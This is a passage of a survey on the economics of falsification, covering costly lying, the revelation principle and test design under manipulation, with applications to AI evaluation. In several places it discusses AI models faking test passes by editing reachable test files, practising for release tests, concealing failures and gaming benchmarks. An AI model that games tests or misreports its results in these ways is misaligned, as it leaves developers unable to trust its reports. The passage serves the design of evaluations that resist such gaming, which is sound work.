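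Lauzier's replacement argument relies on each further unit of damage costing as much as the one before, so it fails here, where the cost is convex. An agent with a convex cost fakes until the next unit costs more than it brings in. If the principal gives the agent the same net reward for showing the truth, the agent's first unit of faking costs little, so it will start to fake on top of the more generous reward. Clausen gives this as the reason that falsification can be optimal in Lacker and Weinberg's model. This is also one way the revelation principle can fail (see the next section).

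According to Clausen, later papers by Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare (1995) and by Crocker and Morgan (1998) similarly find that when the marginal cost of falsification increases, optimal contracts involve falsification in almost every state. Lauzier explains that in Crocker and Morgan's model the smallest lies cost almost nothing, so claims are inflated, but the insurer can still distinguish large losses from small ones because how much a person can exaggerate depends on the real loss.

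### An example with effort and faking

A small invented model shows how much faking a principal should tolerate. An agent's score is e + f, where e is real effort and f is faking. Effort costs the agent e²/2 and faking costs f²/(2g), so a higher g means that the agent is better at faking. The developer pays b per point and values each unit of real effort at 1, but gets nothing from faking. The agent chooses e and f to maximise

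b(e + f) − e²/2 − f²/(2g),

which gives e = b and f = gb. If the costs of effort and faking both count as losses, the total surplus is

e − e²/2 − f²/(2g) = b − (1 + g)b²/2,

which is highest when b = 1/(1 + g).

| Faking ability g | Best reward per point b | Real effort | Faking | Score | Share of score faked | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
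| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 0.05 |

If faking were impossible, the best b would be 1 and the surplus would be 0.5. A falsification-proof reward, with b at zero, would produce no effort and no surplus, so in all three cases the developer does better by tolerating some faking. But the developer can also tolerate too much. With g at 9 and b left at 1, the agent would put in one unit of effort and nine of faking, and the surplus would be −4.

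The share of the score that comes from faking is g/(1 + g) whatever the reward b, because reducing b lowers effort and faking in the same proportion. To change the share, the developer must change g, for example by moving the test files out of the agent's reach.

The result also depends on whose costs count. A human employee who spends a week disguising bad work wastes time that the employer may have to pay for. For a model in training, the cost of faking may be partly wasted computation and partly forgone reward, and forgone reward is not a real loss to anybody. If faking cost society nothing, the best b would be 1 for every g, and the developer would get full effort along with a badly inflated score. This assumes that faking does no harm beyond its cost, which is false if the agent damages a test suite that other people rely on.

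### What an inflated score still reveals

In this simple model, the developer already knows how hard the agent works, because e always equals b. To make the score useful, suppose agents also differ in skill. Effort e lowers the payoff of an agent with skill *a* by e²/(2*a*), so the agent chooses e = *ab* and scores (*a* + g)b.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the developer knows that g is 1 for every agent. Each agent then adds 0.5 to its score by faking. If an agent scores 1.25, the developer can subtract 0.5 and conclude that real effort contributed 0.75. The faking wastes resources, but the developer can still work out how much real effort contributed to each score.

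The developer can't make this correction without knowing g. An agent with a skill of 1.5 and a faking ability of 0.5 scores 1, of which 0.75 is real. An agent with a skill of 0.5 and a faking ability of 2 scores 1.25, of which only 0.25 is real, so the less skilled agent ranks higher. Faking makes scores least informative when agents differ in their ability to fake and the principal can't observe that ability. The section on test design discusses this problem.

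The same model helps to separate falsification from other reasons why a score and the true quality can differ.

- **Random noise** doesn't respond to the reward, and averaging removes it. If chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, the average of 100 independent scores has an error of only 0.1. The faked part of the score remains at gb however many times the developer repeats the test.
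- **Neglect** concerns qualities outside e + f, such as whether code is easy to maintain, so it would remain even if g were zero.
- **Lying** costs nothing, so the constraint requires w(t) ≤ w(s) for every pair of states. A reward that depends only on the agent's unchecked statement must therefore be the same whatever the statement is.

### Replacing bad signals with counterfeits

The agents described so far choose exactly how good to look. Clausen considers an agent that can suppress a bad signal but can't fully control what replaces it. For example, a website owner who fakes a click on an advertisement doesn't know what the advertiser has already recorded about the supposed visitor, so the owner can't tell how suspicious the click will look.

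Clausen begins with three signals, A, B and C. An agent that doesn't work always produces A. Work costs the agent 1 and makes all three signals equally likely. The agent can replace A, at no cost, with a counterfeit B that the principal cannot tell from a real one. In a coding task, A could be a failed test run, B a pass on tests the agent could edit, and C a pass on tests it couldn't reach.

If the agent could not fake anything, the principal would pay the same for B and C, because both prove that the agent worked. This contract fails when the agent can counterfeit, because an idle agent can turn its A into a B and collect the payment. In the best contract, the principal pays only the agent's outside option for A and B and pays more for C.

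Suppose the agent values a payment p at √p and could get nothing elsewhere. If faking is impossible, the cheapest contract pays 2.25 for either B or C, at an average cost of 1.5. If faking is possible, the principal must pay 9 for C and nothing for the other signals, at an average cost of 3. The possibility of faking therefore doubles the cost of getting the agent to work. The agent doesn't fake anything under the new contract, so an observer who looked only for cases of faking would miss this added cost.

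In Clausen's general model, the agent chooses its effort once and then produces a series of signals, some of which it can replace with random counterfeits. His main result is that the principal can always do at least as well with a contract that deters fraud. For an honest bad signal, the principal pays an amount equivalent to what the agent would have received on average by faking, minus any cost of faking. For example, if a counterfeit would earn 10 and cost 2 to make, the principal can pay 8 for the honest bad signal and keep the 2 that the agent would have wasted.

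This is close to Lauzier's replacement and works for a similar reason. Clausen assumes that the agent cannot replace a signal that might itself be counterfeit, so once the principal pays as if the agent had faked, the agent cannot fake again. He also shows how the result can fail. Suppose that faking replaces an A with an A or a B at random, and that the agent may try only once. If the principal also draws A or B at random whenever it sees an A, the agent effectively gets two attempts. Its chance of receiving a B's payment rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so fraud is profitable after all. The result holds again if the agent can retry without limit, but fails if each attempt costs more than the last.

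### Suspicion and leniency

Clausen's payment rule adds one term to Holmstrom's. When the agent strictly prefers to leave a signal alone, the payment p for it satisfies

1/u′(p) = 1/u′(p₋₁) + μ · π_e/π − ν · φ/π.

Here p₋₁ is the previous payment, π is the probability of the signal when the agent works as intended, and π_e is the change in that probability as effort rises. The new term depends on φ, the probability that a counterfeit would look like this signal. If a result appears in 1 per cent of honest runs and 20 per cent of counterfeits, φ/π is 20, and the principal should pay much less for it than for an equally good result that counterfeits rarely resemble. The principal never learns whether a signal is real, so some honest agents lose money because their good results resemble counterfeits.

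Bad signals need the opposite treatment if the agent could have hidden them. The principal should be lenient, because a severe penalty would only encourage the agent to suppress them. When suppression is free, the contract treats all sufficiently bad suppressible signals alike. In a one-period version where suppression has a cost, Clausen finds that the agent should be paid at least as much after bad news that is less costly to suppress as after bad news that is more costly to suppress. A developer following this advice would penalise an agent less for admitting a failure it could easily have concealed than for a failure it had no way to hide.

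Clausen also studies agents who can counterfeit good news when there is no news. To deter them, the principal must treat at least one suspicious good signal no better than no news. As counterfeits become more like real signals, the cost of getting the agent to work never falls and may rise. Once the two are indistinguishable, no contract can make the agent work.

He compares these predictions with online advertising, where Google pays websites for the clicks they send to advertisers. Google discarded suspicious clicks and blacklisted sites that produced too many of them, which fits the model. In 2007, it claimed that undetected fraud made up less than 0.02 per cent of clicks, although security experts publicly disputed this. Google's chief executive argued in 2006 that fraud would correct itself, because advertisers would pay less once they realised that some clicks were bad. His argument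 resembles the case of known g and has the same weakness, since advertisers can discount a website's clicks correctly only if they know what share of them is fake.

The comparison shows that the model is consistent with one company's practices, but doesn't test the model against other explanations. The same is true of Clausen's example of a cover-up, DigiNotar, a Dutch firm that certified the identity of websites. In July 2011, the firm discovered that hackers had entered its servers. It tried to conceal the intrusion and declared bankruptcy that September. Clausen blames inefficient incentives in the computer security industry.

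Clausen's case for deterring all fraud requires the principal to know which signals the agent can suppress, what the counterfeits look like and what they cost. The principal can handle several methods of faking if it knows them all. Clausen notes that if it doesn't, every optimal contract may involve some fraud. When few agents can fake, for example, the principal may lose less by tolerating their fraud than by distorting everyone else's payments. A developer testing a new model may not know how the model could alter the evidence, in which case it cannot calculate how lenient or suspicious to be.

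## The revelation principle and the cost of misreporting

Lauzier and Clausen both replace a scheme that invites faking with one that gives the agent the same net payoff for showing the truth. The revelation principle generalizes this move. Under it, a principal who can achieve an outcome with some scheme can also achieve it by asking the agent to report the state and making the truth the agent's best report. A principal looking for the best scheme then needs to compare only truthful ones. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) trace the idea to Allan Gibbard's 1973 work on voting and the name to a 1982 paper by Baron and Myerson. The principle holds only under certain conditions, and costly falsification often violates them.

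### The proof, and the step that can fail

The proof for a single agent takes three lines. Suppose a scheme delivers outcome g(m) when the agent sends message m. An agent in state s values outcome o at u(o, s), and its best message is m*(s).

1. Because m*(s) is best, u(g(m*(s)), s) ≥ u(g(m), s) for every message m.
2. This holds in particular for m*(t), the message that the agent would have sent in some other state t.
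3. Let a new scheme ask for the state and deliver h(t) = g(m*(t)) when the agent reports t. Then u(h(s), s) ≥ u(h(t), s), so the truth is the best report.

In effect, the principal promises to send the agent's best message on its behalf, so the agent has nothing left to gain by lying.

Line 2 is the step that needs an agent in every state to be able to send every message at no cost. If an agent in state s could never have sent m*(t), the old scheme never offered it that outcome, but the new one might. When messages have costs, the argument goes through only if

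c(s, t) ≥ c(s, m*(t)) − c(s, m*(s)).

Posing as t under the new scheme must cost the agent at least as much as switching from its own message to t's would have cost under the old scheme.

### What the principle does not promise

Even where the revelation principle holds, the best truthful scheme may serve the principal poorly. In Laffont and Martimort's basic model, a supplier knows its own costs but the buyer doesn't. Suppose q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer, and the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4 per unit. A buyer who knew the cost would order 8 units from a low-cost supplier and 6 from a high-cost one, pay exactly the supplier's cost, and gain 25 on average.

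If only the supplier knows its cost, a cheap supplier can claim to be expensive and keep 2 on every unit. In the best truthful scheme, the buyer orders only 4 units from an expensive supplier, to make that claim less profitable. It pays a cheap supplier 24 for 8 units that cost 16 to make, so the supplier earns an agency rent of 8. The buyer's average gain falls to 20. By the revelation principle, no other scheme, truthful or not, would do better.

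If the principal bases a reward only on the agent's unchecked statements, the reward must, as before, be the same whatever the agent says. The agent then has no reason to lie, but its truthful reports are of no use to the principal. Payments that depend on later outcomes or on other agents' reports can avoid this problem, as a later section explains.

### When B must pose as C

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the revelation principle holds if the messages available to an agent depend on its true state. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates their example of a case where it fails. An agent can be one of three types, A, B or C, where a type is the state that the agent knows and the principal doesn't. Type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. This could happen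 if polishing work can make it look one grade better than it is, but never two.

All three types want a prize, and the principal wants to give it to B and C but not to A. A truthful scheme would have to reward the report "B", and A would then send that report. A lottery doesn't help, because A can report "B" at no cost and so must win at least as often as B does. But if the principal rewards only the report "C", B can send that report and win the prize, while A cannot. This gives the principal the outcome it wants, but it requires B to misreport.

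Green and Laffont restore the proof with the nested range condition, which requires that if type A can pass as type B, A can also pass as anything B can pass as. If A can pass as B, then A could also have sent whatever B sent under the old scheme, so A had access to B's outcome and preferred its own.

An agent that can only withhold documents satisfies the condition, since leaving out one document and then another is the same as leaving out both. Limited exaggeration violates it. Strausz considers the condition natural in many practical settings, but cites Singh and Wittman (2001), who describe economic settings where it fails.

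Strausz argues that the revelation principle always holds if an outcome includes the evidence that the agent must present. In the example, B would truthfully tell the principal that it is a B, and the principal would reply that a B wins the prize by presenting C's evidence. The principal can achieve the same effect with an ordinary scheme if it has a punishment that every type dislikes, because it can attach that punishment to any evidence it doesn't want to see.

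Kephart accepts a similar construction for costly signals but finds it of little use to a designer, who must still work out which evidence each type should present. The construction also leaves B to bear any cost of pretending.

### When each misreport has a price

Now suppose that any type can pass as any other. Passing as one grade better costs 0.6, type A passing as type C costs 1.2, and looking worse costs nothing. The prize is worth 1 to every type. This example is invented but has the same structure as Green and Laffont's.

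Without payments, the principal can adjust only each type's probability of winning. If A is to win nothing and remain honest, B's probability of winning can be at most 0.6. Above that, A would gain by posing as B, even after bearing the misreporting cost of 0.6. To guarantee B the prize under a truthful scheme, the principal would have to give it to A 40 per cent of the time.

If the principal rewards only "C", B misreports at a cost of 0.6 and always wins a prize worth 1, while A would face a cost of 1.2 and so doesn't try. The principal gets the outcome it wants, but B's net gain is 0.4, compared with 0.6 under the honest lottery. If the principal values B's winning at v, the total is v + 0.4 with misreporting and 0.6v + 0.6 with the lottery, so misreporting is better overall only if v is above 0.5.

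Charging a fee works better than either. Suppose the principal awards the prize for a report of "B" but charges a fee of 0.4. Type A would gain 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0 by posing as B, so it has no reason to lie. Type B gets 0.6 by telling the truth, more than the 0.4 it would get by posing as C. B now wins for certain, and nobody wastes anything on faking.

When developers train a model, they can often choose the reward separately from what they do with the work. A developer could accept grade B code every time and still give it a reward of 0.6 instead of 1. This works only if the model responds to the reward and not to whether the developer accepts its code.

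Kephart and Conitzer make a similar point with car insurance. An insurer wants to cover safe drivers but not risky ones, and can observe only the result of a driving test. A perfect result costs a safe driver 10 in effort and a risky driver 30, while a good result costs them 0 and 15. Cover is worth 12 to the safe driver and 20 to the risky one. Without payments, the insurer must demand a perfect result, which leaves the safe driver with a gain of 2. If it can charge 6 for cover after a good result, the safe driver gains 6 without any effort, and the risky driver would lose 1 by applying.

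### When honesty loses nothing

Payments don't always make honest reporting workable. In the three-grade example, suppose it costs A 2 to pass as C, and the prize is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, since an agent with bad work may well have more to gain from approval. The fee for reporting "B" must be at least 1.4 to keep A honest, but B will pay no more than 1 because it can report "A" for nothing. If the principal instead gives the prize only for reporting "C" and charges a fee of 0.2, B gains 0.2 after the fee and the 0.6 it costs to look like C, while A would lose 0.2 by doing the same.

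Comparing the two schemes shows when this can happen. Write v_A and v_B for the value of the prize to each type. A truthful fee exists only if v_A − v_B is at most c(A, B). Rewarding only "C" works if v_A − v_B is at most c(A, C) − c(B, C). Misreporting can therefore succeed where honesty fails only if

c(A, C) > c(A, B) + c(B, C),

which means that the direct pretence costs more than the two smaller ones combined.

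Kephart's general conditions have the same form and extend results he published with Conitzer in 2016. Each row of the table gives the condition, for all types s and t and every report r, under which a truthful scheme can replace any other scheme. The conditions differ because a principal may want the truthful scheme to preserve more than the original scheme's decisions.

| What the truthful scheme must preserve | Condition on costs |
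|---|---|
| The decisions only | c(s, r) ≤ c(s, t) + c(t, r), unless no chain of possible misreports leads from t to s |
| The decisions and each type's net payoff | c(s, r) ≤ c(s, t) + c(t, r) |
| The decisions and the payments | c(s, r) ≤ c(s, t) whenever t can pass as r |
| The decisions, payments and net payoffs | Every cost is zero or infinite, and the nested range condition holds |

The exception in the top row applies when the principal can pay A to report its type truthfully. If B could not pass as A, either directly or through other types, the principal could raise that payment as high as necessary without attracting B.

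The inequality in the top two rows is the triangle inequality, which in geometry means that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. It holds if the agent can fake in stages, first making A look like B and then altering the result to look like C. It can fail when a type's real qualities help it to fake. For example, a mediocre student may be able to cram for a top mark, but a weak student who buys a mediocre student's certificate is no better at cramming than before.

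The inequality also fails when the cost is convex. If an exaggeration of x costs x²/2, two exaggerations of 1 cost 1 in total, but one exaggeration of 2 costs 2. This fits the earlier finding that optimal contracts tend to involve some falsification when its marginal cost rises. If the cost is proportional to x, the two sides of the inequality are equal and requiring honest reports loses nothing, much as in Lauzier's argument about damaged property.

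The condition in the third row also applies when there are no payments, and it is very demanding. If every type can pass as any other at a finite cost, the condition holds only if each type's lies all cost it the same. Any cost that grows with the size of the lie violates the condition.

A violation means only that misreporting helps in at least one problem with those costs. Kephart illustrates this with a city that stocks food banks in four districts. Residents can travel to another district's bank, which amounts to misreporting where they live. If the city can pay residents whatever it likes, a truthful scheme scores 40 on the city's objective, the highest possible score. If it must leave all residents equally well off, the best truthful scheme scores 30, while a scheme that induces one district's residents to travel scores 35. If it can make no payments but doesn't need to equalise welfare,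 the costs violate the condition in the third row, but a truthful scheme is still best because of these particular residents' food preferences.

### The search for a scheme without the principle

When the revelation principle fails, the principal must decide which signal each type should show. With 20 types and 20 signals, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. For any one assignment, a computer can quickly find payments that make it work or show that none exist. The revelation principle is valuable because it lets the principal consider only the assignment in which each type shows the truth.

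Kephart and Conitzer study how hard it is to determine whether any scheme can achieve a given set of decisions. Combining their results with earlier work by Auletta and colleagues, they find that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. With only two possible decisions, such as approve and reject, it is NP-complete in all eight versions they consider, with or without payments. It is easy in some versions where no two types receive the same decision. Kephart adds that it is equally hard to determine whether anything is lost by requiring honesty in one fully specified problem, although a computer can quickly check the general conditions in the table.

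These results concern the worst case as the number of types grows. A developer who sorts work into five grades with five matching signals has only 3,125 assignments to try, and is more likely to struggle with estimating the costs than with the search.

### Reports to a principal that cannot commit

So far the principal has committed to a rule before the agent reports. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) studies a principal that cannot commit and does what seems best after hearing a costless report. Suppose the quality of an agent's work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants its estimate to match the true quality, the agent wants the estimate to be 0.1 higher than the true quality, and each loses the square of the estimate's distance from its own target.

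If the principal took exact reports at face value, the agent would add 0.1 to every one. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the principal responds with estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. An agent at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. The agent's messages are true but vague. The principal's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. If the agent wanted an extra 0.25 or more, no information would get through.

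If the principal could commit to adding 0.1 to whatever the agent reported, the agent would report the exact truth, and the principal's loss would be only 0.01. Without that commitment, the principal would want to drop the extra 0.1 once it had heard the truth, and an agent that expected this would go back to exaggerating.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik (2009) keeps the assumption that the principal cannot commit to a response in advance, but makes lying costly. Agents then inflate their reports, though the principal can still infer the agent's type from many of them. Low types send distinct reports, while high types pool at the top of the scale, where they cannot exaggerate further.

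In the example, suppose a lie reduces the agent's payoff by the square of the lie's size. In one equilibrium, the exaggeration is zero at the lowest quality and soon approaches 0.1 as quality rises. An agent with quality 0.5 reports about 0.6, and the principal correctly infers 0.5. The agent gains nothing from the lie, but it would do worse by reporting 0.5, because the principal would then infer about 0.4. Agents above about 0.86 all report 1, so the principal cannot tell them apart. The principal's average loss is about 0.0002, less than a hundredth of its loss when lies were free. As with inflated test scores, the principal can make this correction only if it knows how much the agent wants to exaggerate and how much lying reduces the agent's payoff.

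### What "truthful reporting can be incentivised" means

The claim that a principal can make honesty worthwhile means something different in each of these settings.

| Setting | What the claim means |
|---|---|
| Free reports, with commitment | Any achievable outcome is available with truthful reports, but the principal may have to ignore most of what it hears |
| Some misreports free, others impossible | The same holds under the nested range condition; without it, insisting on truth may mean treating B like A |
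| Costly misreports, with payments | Honesty loses nothing if the triangle inequality holds |
| Costly misreports, without payments | Truthful schemes exist, but they may reward deserving agents less often than a scheme that lets them misreport |
| Free reports, without commitment | The agent can be truthful only by being vague, unless it wants what the principal wants |
| Costly lies, without commitment | Reports are not literally true, but the principal can work out the truth from many of them |

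Literal accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reporting scheme. A developer learns more from a model that always overstates its confidence by the same known amount than from one that truthfully reports only whether its confidence is above or below 0.3. A principal can also gain by deliberately leaving room for falsification, as some of the best tests in the next section do.

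## Designing a test that the tested party can fake

Payments can often make honesty worthwhile, but many principals can only approve or reject. A regulator decides whether a car may go on sale, and a developer decides whether to release a model. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, find the best test for such a principal when the agent can fake the test's inputs. Their main example is emissions testing, where some car manufacturers used "defeat devices" that reduced emissions only during the test.

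### The model and its assumptions

Each case has a state s, which measures how far it exceeds the principal's true requirement. Cases at or above 0 are good, and cases below 0 are bad. The principal gains s by approving a case and nothing by rejecting it, while the agent gains 1 from approval whatever the state. Events happen in this order:

1. A designer who shares the principal's interests commits to a test, which gives each displayed state some probability of an "approve" result.
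2. The agent, who knows the test, can covertly make state s look like state t at a cost of γc(t|s).
3. The test produces "approve" or "reject" from the displayed state.
4. The principal sees only this result and makes whichever decision seems best.

The number γ sets how expensive faking is overall. Showing the truth costs nothing, and a bigger pretence costs more. Perez-Richet and Skreta also make two less obvious assumptions about costs:

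- **Upward triangle inequality:** c(t|s) ≤ c(m|s) + c(t|m) whenever s ≤ m ≤ t. This is the triangle inequality from the previous section, applied only to exaggeration.
- **Costlier to top:** c(top|0) ≥ min{c(bottom|0), 1}. Roughly, making a borderline case look like the best possible case costs at least as much as making it look like the worst.

Without payments, the triangle inequality no longer ensures that honesty loses nothing, and here the best test requires some agents to fake.

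### Why the pass mark rises

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's example, states are equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 2, and raising a state by d costs γd/(1 + d). The values below are calculated from their formulas. Perfect decisions would be worth 0.40 per case to the principal, because 40 per cent of cases are good and are worth 1 on average.

Suppose γ is 2 and the test passes every case that displays 0 or more. An agent at −0.5 can display 0 at a cost of 0.67, which is less than approval is worth. Every agent with a bad case above −1 therefore fakes and passes, and the principal's value falls to 0.30.

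Now suppose the pass mark is 1. Making a case at 0 look like 1 costs exactly 1, so the agent can't gain by falsifying a bad case. Raising a good case to the mark costs less than 1, so the agent does this for every good case below 1. All the good cases pass and all the bad ones fail, so the principal's decisions are all correct. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and show that every optimal test in their model relies on it.

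| Pass mark, with γ = 2 | Value if nobody fakes | Value if agents fake whenever it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The higher mark works only if good agents close to the line are willing to fake. An honest agent at 0.5 deserves to pass but fails. A gentler version of the test approves honest agents between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − γc(1|s), which equals their net gain from faking. This makes them indifferent between faking and being honest, but the principal needs them to fake.

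### Why some bad cases must pass

When γ is 1.3, no pass mark is high enough to deter every bad case, because a case at 0 can imitate even the top state, 2, at a cost of only 0.87. If the test approved only cases that displayed 2, every bad case above −1.33 would fake and pass, and the principal's value would be 0.22.

The best test still guarantees approval only to cases that display 2, but it also approves a bad case that shows its true state s with probability 1 − γc(2|s). (One displayed formula in the paper's January 2022 draft misplaces γ, but this expression follows from the definition of the test.) An honest case at −1 has a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. Faking would guarantee approval but reduce its payoff by 0.975, so it would do no better. Good cases fake and pass while bad cases stay honest and usually fail, which raises the principal's value to 0.39.

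When γ is 1, guaranteeing approval to good cases is no longer best for the principal. To deter the worst case, at −3, from faking, the test would have to give it a 17 per cent chance of approval, and the principal's value would be 0.22. The best test approves good cases only 80 per cent of the time, so cases below −2 gain nothing by faking and the test can always reject them. The cut-off is −2 because cases between −2 and 2 are worth zero on average. Raising all their chances of approval equally would bring the principal nothing, and approving cases below −2 would do harm.

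| γ | State needed for the highest chance | Good cases approved | Bad cases approved | Principal's value | Agent's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | All | None | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1.3 | 2 | All | Above −1.33, with a chance of up to 13% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | Above −2, with a chance of up to 13% | 0.31 | 0.16 |

When γ is below 1.25, every approval probability is proportional to γ, and the principal's value is about 0.31γ. At γ = 0, faking is free and the principal learns nothing from the test.

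With productive falsification at γ = 1.5, the principal's decisions are perfect, but faking uses up an average of about 68 per cent of what approval is worth to good agents. In an earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) therefore also derive the best test that no agent has a reason to fake. The agent is better off under this test than under the one the principal prefers, but the principal is worse off.

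Perez-Richet and Skreta don't discuss AI evaluation, so applying their results to it is an extrapolation. The closest parallel is a model that practises on material resembling a release test. If every candidate model does this, the developer should set the pass mark above the true requirement. If only some developers train their models this way, a higher mark will reject good models that haven't practised.

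The random approvals would also be hard to carry out. When γ is 1.3, bad cases show their true states, so a developer who saw a displayed state of −1 would know the model was bad and want to reject it. The test designer therefore has to commit to showing the developer only the final result. The developer doesn't have to commit to following that result, because under the best test it already wants to.

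### When the principal can detect faking

Detection helps even if faking costs nothing. In this invented example, an agent has 30 good cases and 70 bad ones. The principal gains 1 by approving a good case and loses 1 by approving a bad one. The principal can find out how many bad cases the agent disguised, but not which ones.

With an accurate pass-fail test, the agent disguises 30 bad cases as good. Half of the 60 cases that pass are then bad, so the principal is only just willing to approve them. The agent gets 60 approvals and the principal gains nothing.

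Now the designer adds a middle grade. A case that looks good gets the top grade two times in three and the middle grade otherwise. A case that looks bad gets the middle grade one time in seven and otherwise fails. If the agent fakes nothing, the grades come out as follows on average.

| Grade | Good cases | Bad cases | Principal's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 0 | Approve |
| Middle | 10 | 10 | Approve, at break-even |
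| Fail | 0 | 60 | Reject |

When the agent is honest, it gets 40 approvals and the principal gains 20. If the agent disguises even one bad case, more than half of the middle group is bad on average, so the principal rejects the whole group and the agent can count only on top grades. It can disguise at most 30 bad cases, which gives it 40 top grades and therefore no more approvals than it got by being honest.

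Perez-Richet and Skreta call this fall in the value of a grade "devaluation". For problems with only two states, they show that the best test uses a continuous range of grades and gives the principal at least half the value of perfect decisions, even when faking is free. In their numerical analysis, a three-grade test gives the principal at least 80 per cent of what the best test gives. In the example with states from −3 to 2, their three-grade test raises the principal's value from 0 without detection to about 0.27 when faking is free, and from 0.31 to about 0.37 when γ is 1. These results assume perfect detection and, for the most part, that agents can fake only upwards.

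Devaluation deters an agent that cares about its total number of approvals. If each case belonged to a separate agent, one more fake would barely change the average quality of the middle group, so no agent would have a reason not to fake. The same would be true of a model that treats every task separately. A developer could deter a model this way only if the model's reward depended on how the whole batch was graded.

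A developer has a simpler option if it can commit to rejecting work whenever it detects faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that a principal who could make this commitment would make perfect decisions. Devaluation is for cases where the commitment would not be credible, perhaps because the principal would still want to approve work that was mostly good.

An agent may also make claims that cost nothing, for example about its abilities or needs. *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary 2024 paper by the same authors, shows that a principal can ignore such claims and rely entirely on scores that are costly to fake if the scheme it would otherwise use never requires an agent to submit a randomly chosen score. The principal then only needs to publish a rule linking scores to decisions, and the agent decides which score to submit. The best scheme takes this form in several of the approval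 problems that the paper solves. A developer facing a similar problem would gain nothing by asking a model to assess itself in addition to testing it.

### Agents whose ability to fake is unknown

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows what faking costs. Scores are less informative when some agents are better at faking than others and evaluators can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik show in *Muddled Information* (2019) that as the stakes rise, an agent's behaviour reveals more about its ability to fake and less about how it would act without incentives. They also find that showing the behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for those who already see it.

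For AI developers, this suggests a drawback to turning an internal test into a public ranking. Once customers and investors also care about the score, competing developers have more reason to train for it, and each may learn less from the test than before.

In a related paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik study how much weight a decision should give to such a score. The agent has a natural score n and a gaming ability g. The principal sets its decision at y = bx + b₀, where x is the observed score, and wants y to be as close as possible to n. The agent responds by displaying

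x = n + mbg,

where m is how easy the score is to manipulate. Doubling the weight b therefore doubles the gaming.

Suppose m is 1, and n and g are independent, each with variance 1. With the best choice of b₀, the principal's average squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Rule | Weight b | Average squared error |
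|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume that nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A principal who ignores gaming does no better than one who ignores the score. A more careful principal collects new data after agents adapt, re-estimates the weight on the score, and repeats this until the estimate settles at 0.68. This weight is correct for the data, so lowering it slightly barely harms decisions, while reducing gaming and making the data more informative. The best weight is therefore lower, at 0.59.

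The principal will find it hard to keep to this weight. With b at 0.59, agents game less, and the weight that best fits the resulting data is 0.74. If the principal switches to 0.74, gaming increases and the advantage disappears. A developer who repeatedly refits a reward model or a benchmark score to the latest data would be following the third rule in the table, and could do better by deliberately giving the score less weight than the fit gives it.

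Frankel and Kartik note that a competitive market may not allow this restraint. A bank that underweighted credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully. Similarly, a developer could limit how much its own training depends on a benchmark, but would have less influence over how much weight customers give the benchmark when choosing between models.

The result assumes that gaming produces nothing useful and that the principal mainly wants to know n. If the principal cares enough about g, the advice can reverse. A college might value the ability to study for a test because that ability helps in later courses. A developer might want to know how well a model can game tests because that ability is itself dangerous. The developer could then learn more about it by raising the stakes.

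In the earlier model of effort and faking, the principal loses no information if every agent has the same known g. But in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, faking is a problem even when its cost is known, because agents with different states can all display the same state.

### Combining several scores

An evaluator often has several measures, some easier to fake than others. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) considers an intermediary that combines several features of an agent into one score. A principal then uses that score to make a decision, without committing to a decision rule in advance. The most accurate score underweights some features to discourage faking and overweights others so that it is still correct on average.

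An invented example shows why hiding the separate features can help. Suppose a model's quality has a variance of 1. Benchmark A would measure quality exactly if developers didn't fake it, but they can, and their ability to do so also has a variance of 1. Benchmark B can't be faked but contains random noise with a variance of 1. The principal responds with the best linear estimate of quality based on what it sees.

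| What the principal sees | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Only the best combined score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Both results, with commitment to a rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

A principal who sees both results will give each as much weight as the data justify. Developers know this, so they fake A. A principal who sees only a combined score cannot give A more weight than the score does, so developers fake it less. In this example, the combined score achieves about 70 per cent of the improvement that full commitment would bring.

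Ball describes the score as a way to ease the principal's commitment problem. By analogy, an independent evaluator could publish one overall rating of each AI model and keep the separate results private. Customers would lose detail and have to trust how the evaluator weighted the results. They would also be worse off if they needed to know about one particular ability, a case that Ball's single-decision model leaves out.

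Neither Frankel and Kartik nor Ball tests their theories on data. Frankel and Kartik point to a field experiment in which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight demonstrated the value of a method for estimating decision rules that account for manipulation. The experiment is evidence that the general approach can work with people, but not that it would work with AI models.

### Tests taken together or one after another

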